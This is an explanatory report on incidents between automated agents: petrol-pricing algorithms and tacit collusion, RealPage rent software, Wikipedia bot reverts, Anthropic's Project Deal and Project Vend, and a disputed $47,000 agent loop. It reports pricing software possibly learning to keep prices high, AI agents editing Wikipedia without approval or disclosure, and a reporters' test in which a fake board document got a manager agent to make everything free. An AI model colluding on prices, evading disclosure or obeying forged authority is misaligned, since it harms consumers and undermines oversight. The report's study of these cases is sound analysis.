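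According to the 2021 draft, when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre and prices by about 4 cents. Filling a 50-litre tank therefore cost about €2 more, an increase that a driver would be unlikely to notice, let alone report.

### How two programs could learn not to compete

The researchers also found that once every station in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but not more likely to follow a price rise. In the 2021 draft, the more expensive of two adopting stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

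Fast matching takes away the reason to cut prices. Suppose two stations each sell 300 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €30 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and draws enough customers from the other to sell 500 litres an hour, which earns it €40. Once the other station matches the cut, both sell 300 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents and earn €24. If the competitor takes four hours to match, the station that cut first earns €16 more over eight hours than if it had kept its original price. If the competitor takes ten minutes, it earns about €45 less. A program that tries price cuts often enough against such a fast competitor will learn that they reduce its profit.

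The timing also fits this explanation. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. Better demand prediction should have raised margins sooner, whereas programs that learn by trial and error might well need months. The increases were also about as large as those earlier studies found when petrol retailers coordinated their prices.

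### Doubts about the German result

The researchers had no list of the software companies' customers, so a station whose head office hired a faster pricing team in 2017 might look exactly like an adopter. Random mistakes wouldn't create a pattern in which margins rise only when every local station adopts, but systematic mistakes might. If a brand bought software and changed its pricing strategy at the same time, the researchers' instrument couldn't separate the effects of the two.

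The 2021 draft also used a second instrument, the availability and quality of broadband near each station, because most pricing software needs a good internet connection. The results were broadly similar, though somewhat larger. Broadband has no obvious connection with a brand's strategy, so this weakens the objection, but a customer list would settle it much better.

Even if the researchers identified every adopter correctly, higher margins would not prove collusion. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* develops a model in which algorithms raise prices without collusion. When a firm's software is certain to respond to any price cut within minutes, its competitors have less reason to cut, even though no firm is punishing another. In the model, prices can rise for every firm when only one has the faster technology.

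Margins did not change in German two-station markets where only one station adopted an algorithm, which counts against that last prediction but not against the rest of the model. Brown and MacKay also show that prices can reach collusive levels when all firms use fast algorithms, without the strategies that economists usually associate with collusion. The German stations' quick response to price cuts fits either explanation. The year's delay before margins rose is indirect evidence that seems to favour learning. Telling the two explanations apart would probably require access to the software, or at least a way to test how it responds to prices that a researcher chooses.

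German petrol stations changed prices about 18 times a day by early 2024, up from four or five a decade earlier, according to a Bundeskartellamt count reported by PYMNTS. In spring 2026, Germany responded to high fuel prices with a rule that stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) reports fines of up to €100,000 for breaking the rule. Stations can still match each other's price cuts immediately, which researchers had already linked to higher margins.

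Economists at DICE, a competition-economics institute in Düsseldorf, found that margins rose after the noon rule. The rise was particularly sharp in southern Germany, where margins rose by up to an additional 1.2 cents a litre for petrol and 2.4 cents for diesel. Larger companies raised their margins less, possibly because they were more afraid of the competition authority. These increases are similar in size to the effects in the software study, but they followed a change in the pricing rules rather than new software. So it is hard to tell from a rise in margins alone what caused it.

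Clark and Ershov themselves write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* goes further, repeating the working paper's figures and saying they "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) presents the German case as an established example of algorithmic collusion. A safer reading is that pricing software probably raised margins where competing stations all used it, and that tacit collusion is one plausible reason.

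On that reading, the German case probably involves realised harm, but it is unusual because the loss is an average over many stations and months. No driver can show that an algorithm made them overpay on a particular day, and a harm this gradual does not fit easily into a database of separate events.

It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. Clark and Ershov explain that competition law in most countries focuses on communication between competitors, so a station that adopts pricing software on its own initiative breaks no rule, even if prices then rise. In 2018 the Monopolkommission, which advises the German government on competition, said that more evidence was needed before changing the law. It suggested that, if such evidence appeared, firms accused of anticompetitive behaviour might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. Clark and Ershov propose that authorities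 start with a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. This would be fairly inexpensive and would provide facts where the German study is weakest.

### Sellers on Bol.com

In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi analysed more than two months of prices for around 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, where many separate sellers compete. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe this research too broadly when they say that similar effects have appeared "among the largest online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium", since it covered only one marketplace.

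Sellers on Bol.com compete for the Buy Box, the offer shown most prominently on a product's page. Wieting and Sapi found that sellers who used algorithms sometimes raised the Buy Box price and sometimes lowered it. They also found that algorithms did better when other algorithms were present, which they considered consistent with collusion.

Prices moved in both directions, so whether a shopper loses seems to depend on the product and on who else is selling it. A count of algorithmic sellers would therefore be a poor measure of harm. "Consistent with collusion" is a fairly weak claim, since Brown and MacKay's model predicts that fast algorithms can benefit from each other without colluding. Their evidence also comes from online retailers, including sellers of medicines, and shows that differences in price between retailers went along with differences in pricing technology.

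The Bol.com data are useful mainly as evidence from a second setting. The products and sellers differ from those in the petrol market, and sellers compete for a single prominent position, yet the researchers again found that algorithms gained from competing with other algorithms. However, the data cover only two months, compared with three years for the German records. If programs on Bol.com needed a year to learn to avoid price cuts, two months of data would not show it.

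### RealPage and the landlords

The best-known legal case about pricing software concerns flats in the United States. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords daily. Fortune (2025) reported critics' claims that the software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, which let them follow each other's moves and push rents up. The German stations, by contrast, could see each other's prices because the law made them public.

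RealPage may not belong among agent-to-agent incidents. When one company's program advises many landlords, the shared program and data can cause harm without two separate systems ever responding to each other. Landlords could also, in principle, ignore the software's recommendations. The case therefore looks more like competitors taking advice from the same consultant, an arrangement lawyers call hub-and-spoke, with the software company as the hub.

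Competing petrol stations in Germany may also have used the same developer's software. Harrington (2024) notes that one developer, a2i Systems, had many German customers. The researchers could not see which software a station used, so they could not tell whether two competitors' programs had learned separately to avoid price cuts or were the same developer's product. Clark and Ershov want their census to cover this distinction too, because the two situations may call for different remedies.

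The legal outcome in the United States is now mostly settled, although no court has decided whether RealPage broke the law:

- **The federal case.** The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, and the two sides agreed a settlement in November 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), they did so without a trial and without any admission by RealPage. A judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported.
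- **The renters' case.** Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.
- **State cases.** Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, settled with several states in 2025 for $7 million and agreed not to use RealPage to set rents. North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement, WSOC-TV reported.

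Under the federal settlement, RealPage pays no damages. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it must stop using competitors' confidential information to help landlords set rents, accept a court-appointed monitor, and cooperate with the government's case against property managers that used its software. Because the remedy deals with the data behind the recommendations, it would not address two programs that learned from public prices, as the German ones may have done.

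The renters' settlement shows how much easier a case becomes when one company holds the records. It covers people who rented a home between October 2018 and November 2025 in a property with a licence for RealPage's software. The official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, run by Angeion Group, includes a list of properties, so renters can check whether their building used the software. German drivers can't look up whether a petrol station uses pricing software, and the economists who studied the stations couldn't either.

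But the companies that settled deny any wrongdoing, and according to the settlement website, the court "has not decided who is right or wrong". The $360 million they agreed to pay to end the case does not measure how much the software raised rents. The public knows which buildings used RealPage, but no court has ruled on how it affected rents there. For German petrol, there is a careful estimate of the effect on prices but no list of the stations that used the software.

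Legal scholars also disagree about which part of competition law fits such cases. Brunton (2026), in *Tackling Algorithmic Collusion Without Reinventing the Wheel*, argues that one algorithm can influence a whole market even when the competitors using it neither communicate nor intend to coordinate. Brunton would therefore use the rules against abuse of a dominant position rather than those against cartels, which require an agreement. The dominance rules might reach a software company with a large share of the market, but they would be harder to apply to two small stations with separate programs, because neither is dominant.

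### Language-model pricing agents

All of these cases involve older pricing software. The Amazon bots followed fixed multipliers, and the price data in the 2021 draft of the German study end in December 2018, before companies had language-model agents that could set prices. In simulations, simple learning programs can reach high prices and punish competitors that cut prices. Schildknecht (2026) confirmed this in a replication in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, but these simulations are not evidence about language models in real markets.

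The field studies don't show whether language-model agents would keep prices high when competing with each other, or whether two agents built on the same model would do so more easily than two built on different ones. Sellers sharing a model would somewhat resemble the RealPage case, since one provider would serve many competitors, even if the sellers shared no confidential data. The studies also don't show whether such an agent would need a year to learn, as the German software may have. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about pricing and might infer from the start that price wars reduce profits.

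The German method might also fail to detect these agents. It relied on a visible change when stations switched to software that reacted faster. A shop that replaces a pricing bot with a language-model agent may change its prices as often and as quickly as before, so there would be no sharp change to detect.

The German researchers had nothing equivalent to a language-model agent's transcript. A remark in a transcript such as "the competitor will match any cut, so hold the price" would be more informative than months of data on margins. Written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why a model acted, so an investigator would still want to compare it with the prices.

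## Maintenance bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes most of the kinds of data that investigators of the Flash Crash and German petrol prices had to request from firms or infer. Every page has a public history that records who changed it, when, and the text before and after. Volunteers run bots to do repetitive work such as undoing vandalism, checking spelling and repairing links, and these bots normally edit from their own accounts. They are rule-based and not AI agents, but thousands of them have worked on the same encyclopedia.

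In 2017, two research teams used Wikipedia's edit histories to study how often maintenance bots work against each other. One team found conflicts that sometimes lasted years, while the other found mostly routine upkeep.

### How the first study counted fights

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010, roughly its first ten years. It measured disagreement by counting reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

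To find reverts, the researchers computed a hash of each article's full text after every edit. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and identical texts produce identical codes. If versions 5 and 7 of an article have the same hash and version 6 has a different one, whoever saved version 7 reverted whoever saved version 6. The method doesn't depend on an article's language or subject, so they could apply it to whole editions at once.

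To find the bots, the researchers checked the user pages of 6,627 accounts they suspected were bots, most of which had some spelling of "bot" in the name. Most of the accounts they had to check by hand belonged to people or vandals. They identified 1,549 bots and linked each one to its human owner.

Over the ten years, each bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times, while human editors reverted each other an average of 3 times. The average for bots was 185 in the Portuguese edition and 24 in the German one. These figures partly reflect how much bots edit. The gap between Portuguese and German bots disappeared once the researchers allowed for the number of edits, and reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'.

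Tsvetkova and colleagues based their claim of long-running conflict on tracking pairs of bots over time. Successive reverts between two bots were typically about a month apart and sometimes continued for years. The bots in a pair also reverted each other more equally than people did. The researchers concluded that bots designed to cooperate "may end up in continuous disagreement". They thought this was probably because volunteers ran bots individually and had no formal way to coordinate with other owners.

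"Even Good Bots Fight: The Case of Wikipedia" found that most of the disagreement between bots involved those that maintained links between language editions. According to the paper, this disagreement probably stopped after 2013, when many editions began to take these links from a central database called Wikidata.

The study attracted a lot of press coverage, including interviews in Wired and on the BBC. In a research newsletter by Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer (2017), Halfaker objected that the researchers had not considered whether what they measured was conflict.

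### One edit read two ways

Halfaker pursued the objection with Stuart Geiger in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017). The paper examined two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, that the first study's team had mentioned to journalists as an example of conflict.

Both bots repair redirects, which are pages that send a reader from one title to another. When someone renames an article, older redirects still point to the previous title, which is now a redirect itself. Bots find these chains and point the first page directly at the article.

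The page in this case had the title "Japan-United States relations", with a hyphen. It became a redirect in July 2008, when an editor renamed the article to use a longer dash. The page's history then looks like this:

| Date | Account | Title the page redirects to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | The Transhumanist (a person) | Japan–United States relations |
| 15 February 2009 | Xqbot | Japan – United States relations |
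| 15 September 2009 | DarknessBot | Japan–United States relations |

The third version is identical to the first, so DarknessBot's edit counts as a revert of Xqbot's under the hash method. This page alone would suggest that the two bots had opposing rules about spaces around dashes.

Xqbot and DarknessBot had the same rule and ran the same code. On 15 February a second person renamed the article to add the spaces, and Xqbot updated the redirect less than five hours later. On 15 September a third person removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. The page would have ended up the same if the bots had swapped places. Any disagreement was between the two people who changed the punctuation, and the site's style guide may have changed in the seven months between their edits. The second renaming alone produced 24 more apparent reverts within a few minutes, because other redirects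 to the article also needed updating.

All the information needed to explain the edit was public, but it wasn't in the history of the page where the "revert" happened. A researcher had to look up when people had renamed the main article and know what redirect bots do.

Links between language editions created the same pattern on a larger scale. Before Wikidata, each article's text listed links to the same article in other languages. When an editor renamed an English article, bots had to update the links in the other editions, then undo those updates if the article was renamed back. Once Wikidata held the links, the lists were redundant. In March 2013 the bot Addbot removed them from English Wikipedia, undoing 146,614 edits by other bots in twenty days. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission and set up a public page to coordinate the work across editions.

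### How much was routine upkeep

Geiger and Halfaker built a new dataset covering seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016. It contains 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another, including 561,936 in encyclopedia articles. Half of the article reverts came more than 62 days after the edit they undid. In 93.9 per cent of article reverts, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page.

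That last figure seems to contradict the first study's finding that bots tend to return each other's reverts. The results probably differ because Tsvetkova and colleagues counted reverts between each pair of bots across a whole edition, whereas Geiger and Halfaker counted them page by page. Two redirect bots that take turns cleaning up after renamings will each revert the other many times, always on different pages. When those reverts are counted by pair, this looks like a long, evenly matched fight.

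Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by purpose using edit summaries, the short notes that describe each change. They wrote more than 60 text patterns to recognise particular kinds of work and read random samples of the edits to check that the patterns classified them correctly. Redirects and language links accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts in articles. Much of the rest was also routine. For example, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page against editing, and another removes it when the lock expires, often after exactly 7 or 30 days.

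They estimated that no more than 4 per cent of the reverts were genuine conflict. This figure includes the fights they had identified, the reverts they couldn't classify, and those whose summaries contained the word "revert". A stricter estimate counted only reverts that came within 180 days and involved a pair with more than one revert on the same page. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5 per cent.

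The 4 per cent figure is safer to use because the stricter filter drops any case in which a faulty bot wipes out another bot's good work once and the other never returns to the page. Such a case could do more damage than a long exchange over formatting. Both estimates also depend on edit summaries, which programmers write in advance and can be wrong when a bot malfunctions.

Neither figure applies directly to the first study's ten years. English Wikipedia had more than seven times as many bot-on-bot reverts in articles in 2013 as in 2010, and the Wikidata clean-up must have increased the share of reverts that were routine. But the redirect example dates from 2009, and Tsvetkova and colleagues traced most of the reverts to link bots, so routine work probably dominated the earlier period too.

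Geiger and Halfaker were long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site. These ties gave them the knowledge to interpret the edits, but also some interest in a favourable result. They published their code, data and samples, so others can check their classifications.

### What the real conflicts did

Some bots did work against each other. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form that repeated the article's title. FrescoBot shortened such links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 back-and-forth reverts, before anyone noticed. Both forms look the same to a reader, so the only harm was some wasted edits and a cluttered page history.

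The most intense exchange of reverts took place in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. Its edit summaries still described each deletion as "Rescuing 1 sources". AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the text back, and CyberBot II deleted it again. They reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on the article on the foreign relations of the Central African Republic.

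Readers may have found damaged references during those days, but the interaction between the bots probably did not cause the harm. CyberBot II would have broken the references by itself, and without AnomieBOT they would have stayed broken. The highest daily count of reverts in the dataset therefore came from one faulty bot and another repairing the damage.

A smaller case from August 2009 fits the definition of an agent-to-agent incident better. Editors had decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles, but forgot to remove a notice marking the short name as correct. Another bot, RussBot, read the notice and moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. Each bot followed its instructions, and the problem arose only because both were running. The harm was slight, with some articles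 briefly in the wrong category.

The operators in all these cases had no quarrel with each other, but Mathbot was also involved in a dispute between operators. It linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list articles with similar names, and other bots replaced these links because Wikipedia's guidelines discourage them. Mathbot's operator insisted that the links were useful and asked the other operators to make an exception. Dozens of people joined the argument, which ran to 17,500 words over two months. They finally agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in its main lists and keep separate lists for the mathematics editors.

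In the page histories, this dispute would look much like the one with FrescoBot, because in both, another bot changes Mathbot's links and Mathbot changes them back. Even with a complete log, a reader could tell only that two agents acted against each other, not whether anyone was harmed or either operator objected. The same problem would arise if one company's agent kept cancelling orders that another company's agent had placed. The cancellations might be a fault or corrections that both companies wanted.

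### Bot approval and named operators

English Wikipedia has had a Bot Approvals Group in some form since 2004. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator must get approval for each task, usually after a short supervised trial. The bot's page must identify the operator's Wikipedia account, though not necessarily their legal name, and the operator has to answer complaints and repair any damage. Bots must leave informative edit summaries, which is partly why Geiger and Halfaker could classify so many reverts. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task.

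The first study's explanation, that owners had no formal way to coordinate, therefore leaves out a lot. It may be more accurate for work across language editions, because the larger editions approve bots separately and have their own naming rules.

Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much Wikipedia's bot approval process helps, since nobody has compared Wikipedia with a similar site that lacks one. On English Wikipedia, the median time before one bot reverted another rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that stronger approval systems may have contributed by reducing rapid conflicts, but bots removing years-old language links would also have raised the median.

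Approval doesn't prevent every conflict, since AnomieBOT and CyberBot II were both approved. The policy's requirements don't include testing a new bot alongside those already running, and a short trial could easily miss a bot like FrescoBot that visits only every month or two.

The evidence for named operators is better, though it comes from individual cases. When several people complained about CyberBot II, its operator quickly switched it off, fixed the bug and posted an explanation. Mathbot's operator fixed the link format after someone raised the issue. In the category mix-up, RussBot's operator noticed the problem, removed the outdated notice and wrote to Cydebot's operator suggesting a way to prevent a repeat.

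Wikipedia's rules for bots depend on operators coming forward. In March 2026 an AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote and edited articles without approval, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and an editor blocked the account. The agent later named someone as its operator, but editors had no reliable way to confirm this, and the person The Wikipedian believed was responsible had not replied to its questions.

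In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said that OpenAI's agents had also tried to edit Wikipedia pages without the disclosure and approval that bots need (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). An undisclosed agent's edits appear in the public history like anyone else's, but a researcher counting how often bots revert each other would probably miss them. Identifiers for AI agents could help researchers find these edits.

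## Agents that negotiate, run shops and answer customers

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran two experiments in which language-model agents traded real goods for real money in its offices. These experiments provide some of the most detailed public evidence on how such agents deal with each other. There is much less evidence from ordinary business. Companies use agents to negotiate and to answer customers, but usually with a person on the other side. The best-known story of two agents running up a large bill comes from a start-up that was building a product to prevent such bills.

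### A marketplace for Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each person had a $100 budget. They first spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent.

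The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language with no set procedure. Nobody could step in once trading began, even to approve a purchase. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way outside an experiment.

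Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The employees did not know that the models differed, and they learned which market was real only after answering a survey. The real market was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

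Anthropic estimated the effect of the model by comparing the same person, or the same item, across markets.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
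| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

The median price was $12, so a difference of about $2.50 is substantial. People in the real market took part in about five deals each, which suggests that a weaker agent would have cost someone roughly $14 over the week through prices alone. Some gaps were much larger. For example, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35.

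Anthropic also reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 gap in the like-for-like comparison, so part of it probably reflects which items sold. Anthropic acknowledges that even the like-for-like figures may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

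None of this caused actual harm, because the Haiku agents took part only in the simulated markets and the $35 ruby sale never took place. The experiment shows that a weaker agent can cost its user money, but everyone in the market with real trades had the same model.

### Whether the losers noticed

Participants scored the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning the deal favoured neither side. The average scores were nearly identical, at 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents.

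The survey also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

The rankings are weaker evidence for this than the fairness ratings. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. People were also ranking everything their agents had bought and sold, and someone might reasonably prefer the market in which they paid a few dollars more for a better lamp. Still, participants could compare four versions of their own week, which no ordinary customer can do, and many didn't prefer the stronger agent's results.

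Telling an agent to bargain hard did not measurably help. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they also set asking prices about $26 higher. The advantage was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for asking price. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions affect how well their agents perform.

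The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at Anthropic, which sells both models and benefits if customers believe the more advanced one gets better deals. Anthropic published its statistical methods and cites a separate 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that reached similar conclusions about model size. The gaps could be larger, or different in kind, in a market where companies try to exploit each other's agents.

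In the clearest mistake in the real market, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had only a short interview to go on and couldn't ask him, so the mistake came mostly from missing information rather than from bargaining with the seller's agent.

### A manager that approved most requests

Anthropic's other experiment was a small office shop, which it ran with the company Andon Labs. At first a single agent, Claudius, managed the shop and lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling below cost. For the second phase, described in its *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's financial requests, and the two agents discussed the business in their own Slack channel.

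Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items fell by half. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many, nearly nine in ten of the total. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Replacing discounts with refunds could easily cost the shop more than it saved. On a $10 item, one full refund costs as much as five 20 per cent discounts. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash.

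Anthropic gives no dollar figure for the failures between the two agents, and one would be hard to calculate from the shop's accounts. During the same period, the company gave Claudius newer models and better tools, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Some of the refunds may also have been deserved.

Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. A study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A manager built on the same model as its worker may be a poor check on the worker's judgement. Anthropic had more success with a third agent, Clothius, which made T-shirts and other merchandise. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius had a clearly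 separate job.

Cash also failed as a check when an engineer asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Cash proposed a $260 contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other depending on how the market price moved. Neither agent saw a problem. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. This was a near miss, though Claudius might well have made the same mistake alone.

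The overnight conversations were more clearly a result of having two agents. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night and had drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". One agent wrote that a session had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. The main harm was presumably wasted computing time, which Anthropic does not report. Firmer instructions eventually solved the problem.

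Anthropic later let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the shop in their newsroom. Claudius received a fake document in which the company's board appeared to suspend Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed it to Cash, the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted it, and everything became free. The reporters were trying to break the system, so this is a demonstrated vulnerability. It shows that a manager agent can lose its authority through the worker agent it is supposed to supervise.

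### Commercial agents mostly deal with people

Project Deal and Project Vend were pilots run by the model's developer, which could read every message on both sides and publish what it found. Commercial deployments are larger, but they rarely have an agent on each side. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within limits that Walmart sets. Reid and colleagues report that people still negotiate for the suppliers, as they do for the freight carriers that deal with HappyRobot's agents.

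Some commercial markets have automated systems on both sides. Advertising systems from Google and Meta, for example, set their own bids in auctions that finish in milliseconds. But these aren't yet language-model agents, so they provide little evidence about how such agents would handle an open-ended negotiation.

In customer service, the operators on the company side are often known. SiriusXM, a US radio company, has an agent called Harmony that can access account histories and give refunds. The insurer Allianz has one called Nemo that assesses simple claims. Customers can use general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes without a risk department's approval.

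Customers' agents had begun to use company services by mid-2026. The market overview by Reid and colleagues is good evidence that these agents have begun to interact with companies' service agents, but it doesn't name a company where this happened, give a date or a loss, or establish that any of these interactions caused harm.

The limits that companies put on their service agents may have kept losses small so far. Many of these agents follow a handbook and refuse to answer when they can't find a relevant source. When one agent passes a customer to another, it usually hands over the whole request, and often only one agent is active at a time. The company's own agents therefore have few chances to misunderstand each other. These arrangements offer less protection when the other agent belongs to a customer, because the company did not design that agent and has probably never tested it.

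Customer-service failures are easier to document when the customer is human. Vectara's *awesome-agent-failures*, a community list of agent failures, includes a ruling that ordered Air Canada to pay $812 after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The operator and the loss are known because the customer relied on the chatbot's promise, found that the airline would not honour it, and complained. If an agent had made the booking, the traveller might never have seen the promise.

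### The $47,000 loop

Many articles about AI agents repeat a story about a company that had four agents researching market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and they kept replying to each other for 11 days without anyone stopping them, which cost $47,000 in model fees. If it happened as described, this was an agent-to-agent incident with a clear financial loss.

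Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, names Teja Kusireddy as the source of the story and cites a Tech Startups article from 14 November 2025 on Kusireddy's account. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story further back, to a Medium post. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes it to GetOnStack, a start-up developing a platform with built-in spending and loop limits. ZenML warns that the account is partly a pitch for this platform. Data Party THU's first-person summary in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* also includes the pitch.

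The published figures don't add up to $47,000. ZenML gives the weekly costs as $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, after which the team stopped the loop. These total $25,658, leaving $21,342 unexplained. Data Party THU's wording could mean that the agents kept running after the fourth week, which could account for the rest, but it gives no later figures.

The timing is also odd. If the team stopped the 11-day loop at the end of the fourth week, it would have started in the middle of the third, too late to have caused the sevenfold rise in costs in the second week.

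A bill of $47,000 over 11 days is about $178 an hour. Nobody has said which model the agents used, but Anhaia says Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $3 per million tokens, or fragments of words, that it reads. If the agents reread 200,000 tokens of conversation before each reply, a reply would cost about 60 cents, and they would need to send one every 12 seconds to reach that rate. With 10,000 tokens, they would need about 100 replies a minute, which is hardly possible for two agents taking turns. So the bill is possible if the conversation was extremely long or many copies of it ran at once, but ZenML and Anhaia describe neither.

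Later versions added details. According to Anhaia, the Medium post mentioned only "four LangChain agents" (LangChain is a toolkit for building agents). The Tech Startups article gave them roles in research, analysis, verification and summary. Anhaia quotes the verifier asking the analyser to "please clarify section 3.2", but gives no source for the quotation. In *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, Okodi writes that the two exchanged messages "thousands of times".

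The date has shifted as well. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop* places the loop four months after July 2025, in November. But GetOnStack reportedly spent six weeks rebuilding its systems after the loop, and Tech Startups covered the story on 14 November. If the rebuilding was finished by then, the loop must have ended by early October. The November date probably comes from the press coverage.

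Accounts also differ on how the team found out. ZenML says the team identified and stopped the process in the fourth week, while Anhaia writes that the team learned of the problem only from the monthly invoice.

Goryachev calls the loop "a real documented incident", Anhaia writes that the number is real, and Vectara lists the loop among real-world failures. The versions that give a source lead back to the same first-person account, so the story has less support than the repetition suggests. Goryachev, Anhaia and ZenML don't reproduce an invoice or a log of the messages.

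The account was published in 2025, and the mechanism is plausible, since Cash and Claudius also talked for hours with nothing to stop them. But the loop itself remains unverified, as do its date, its length and the size of the bill. GetOnStack ran all four agents and would have had their records, so it could have settled most of these doubts by publishing the invoice and a sample of the messages.

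Anhaia recommends several defences that would make sense even if the story were false. One is to hash each request and stop the agents when a hash repeats. Like the method for finding reverts on Wikipedia, this detects only identical text, so it could miss two language models that keep asking for the same clarification in different words. A limit on spending per conversation would stop them regardless of wording.

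### Why a bad bargain looks like an ordinary one

A runaway loop eventually produces a bill that someone questions. A bad bargain produces a completed sale at a believable price.

In Project Deal, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one market, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38 in another. If the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80, both would be better off at either price. But the seller got $27 less with the weaker agent, and could not tell this from the $38 sale alone.

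Judging how well the seller's agent bargained requires knowing the most the buyer was willing to pay, which is in the buyer's instructions to their agent. Anthropic had both sides' instructions and a second market for comparison. Two companies whose agents negotiated would each have only their own instructions, and a marketplace operator that stored every message would not normally know either side's limit.

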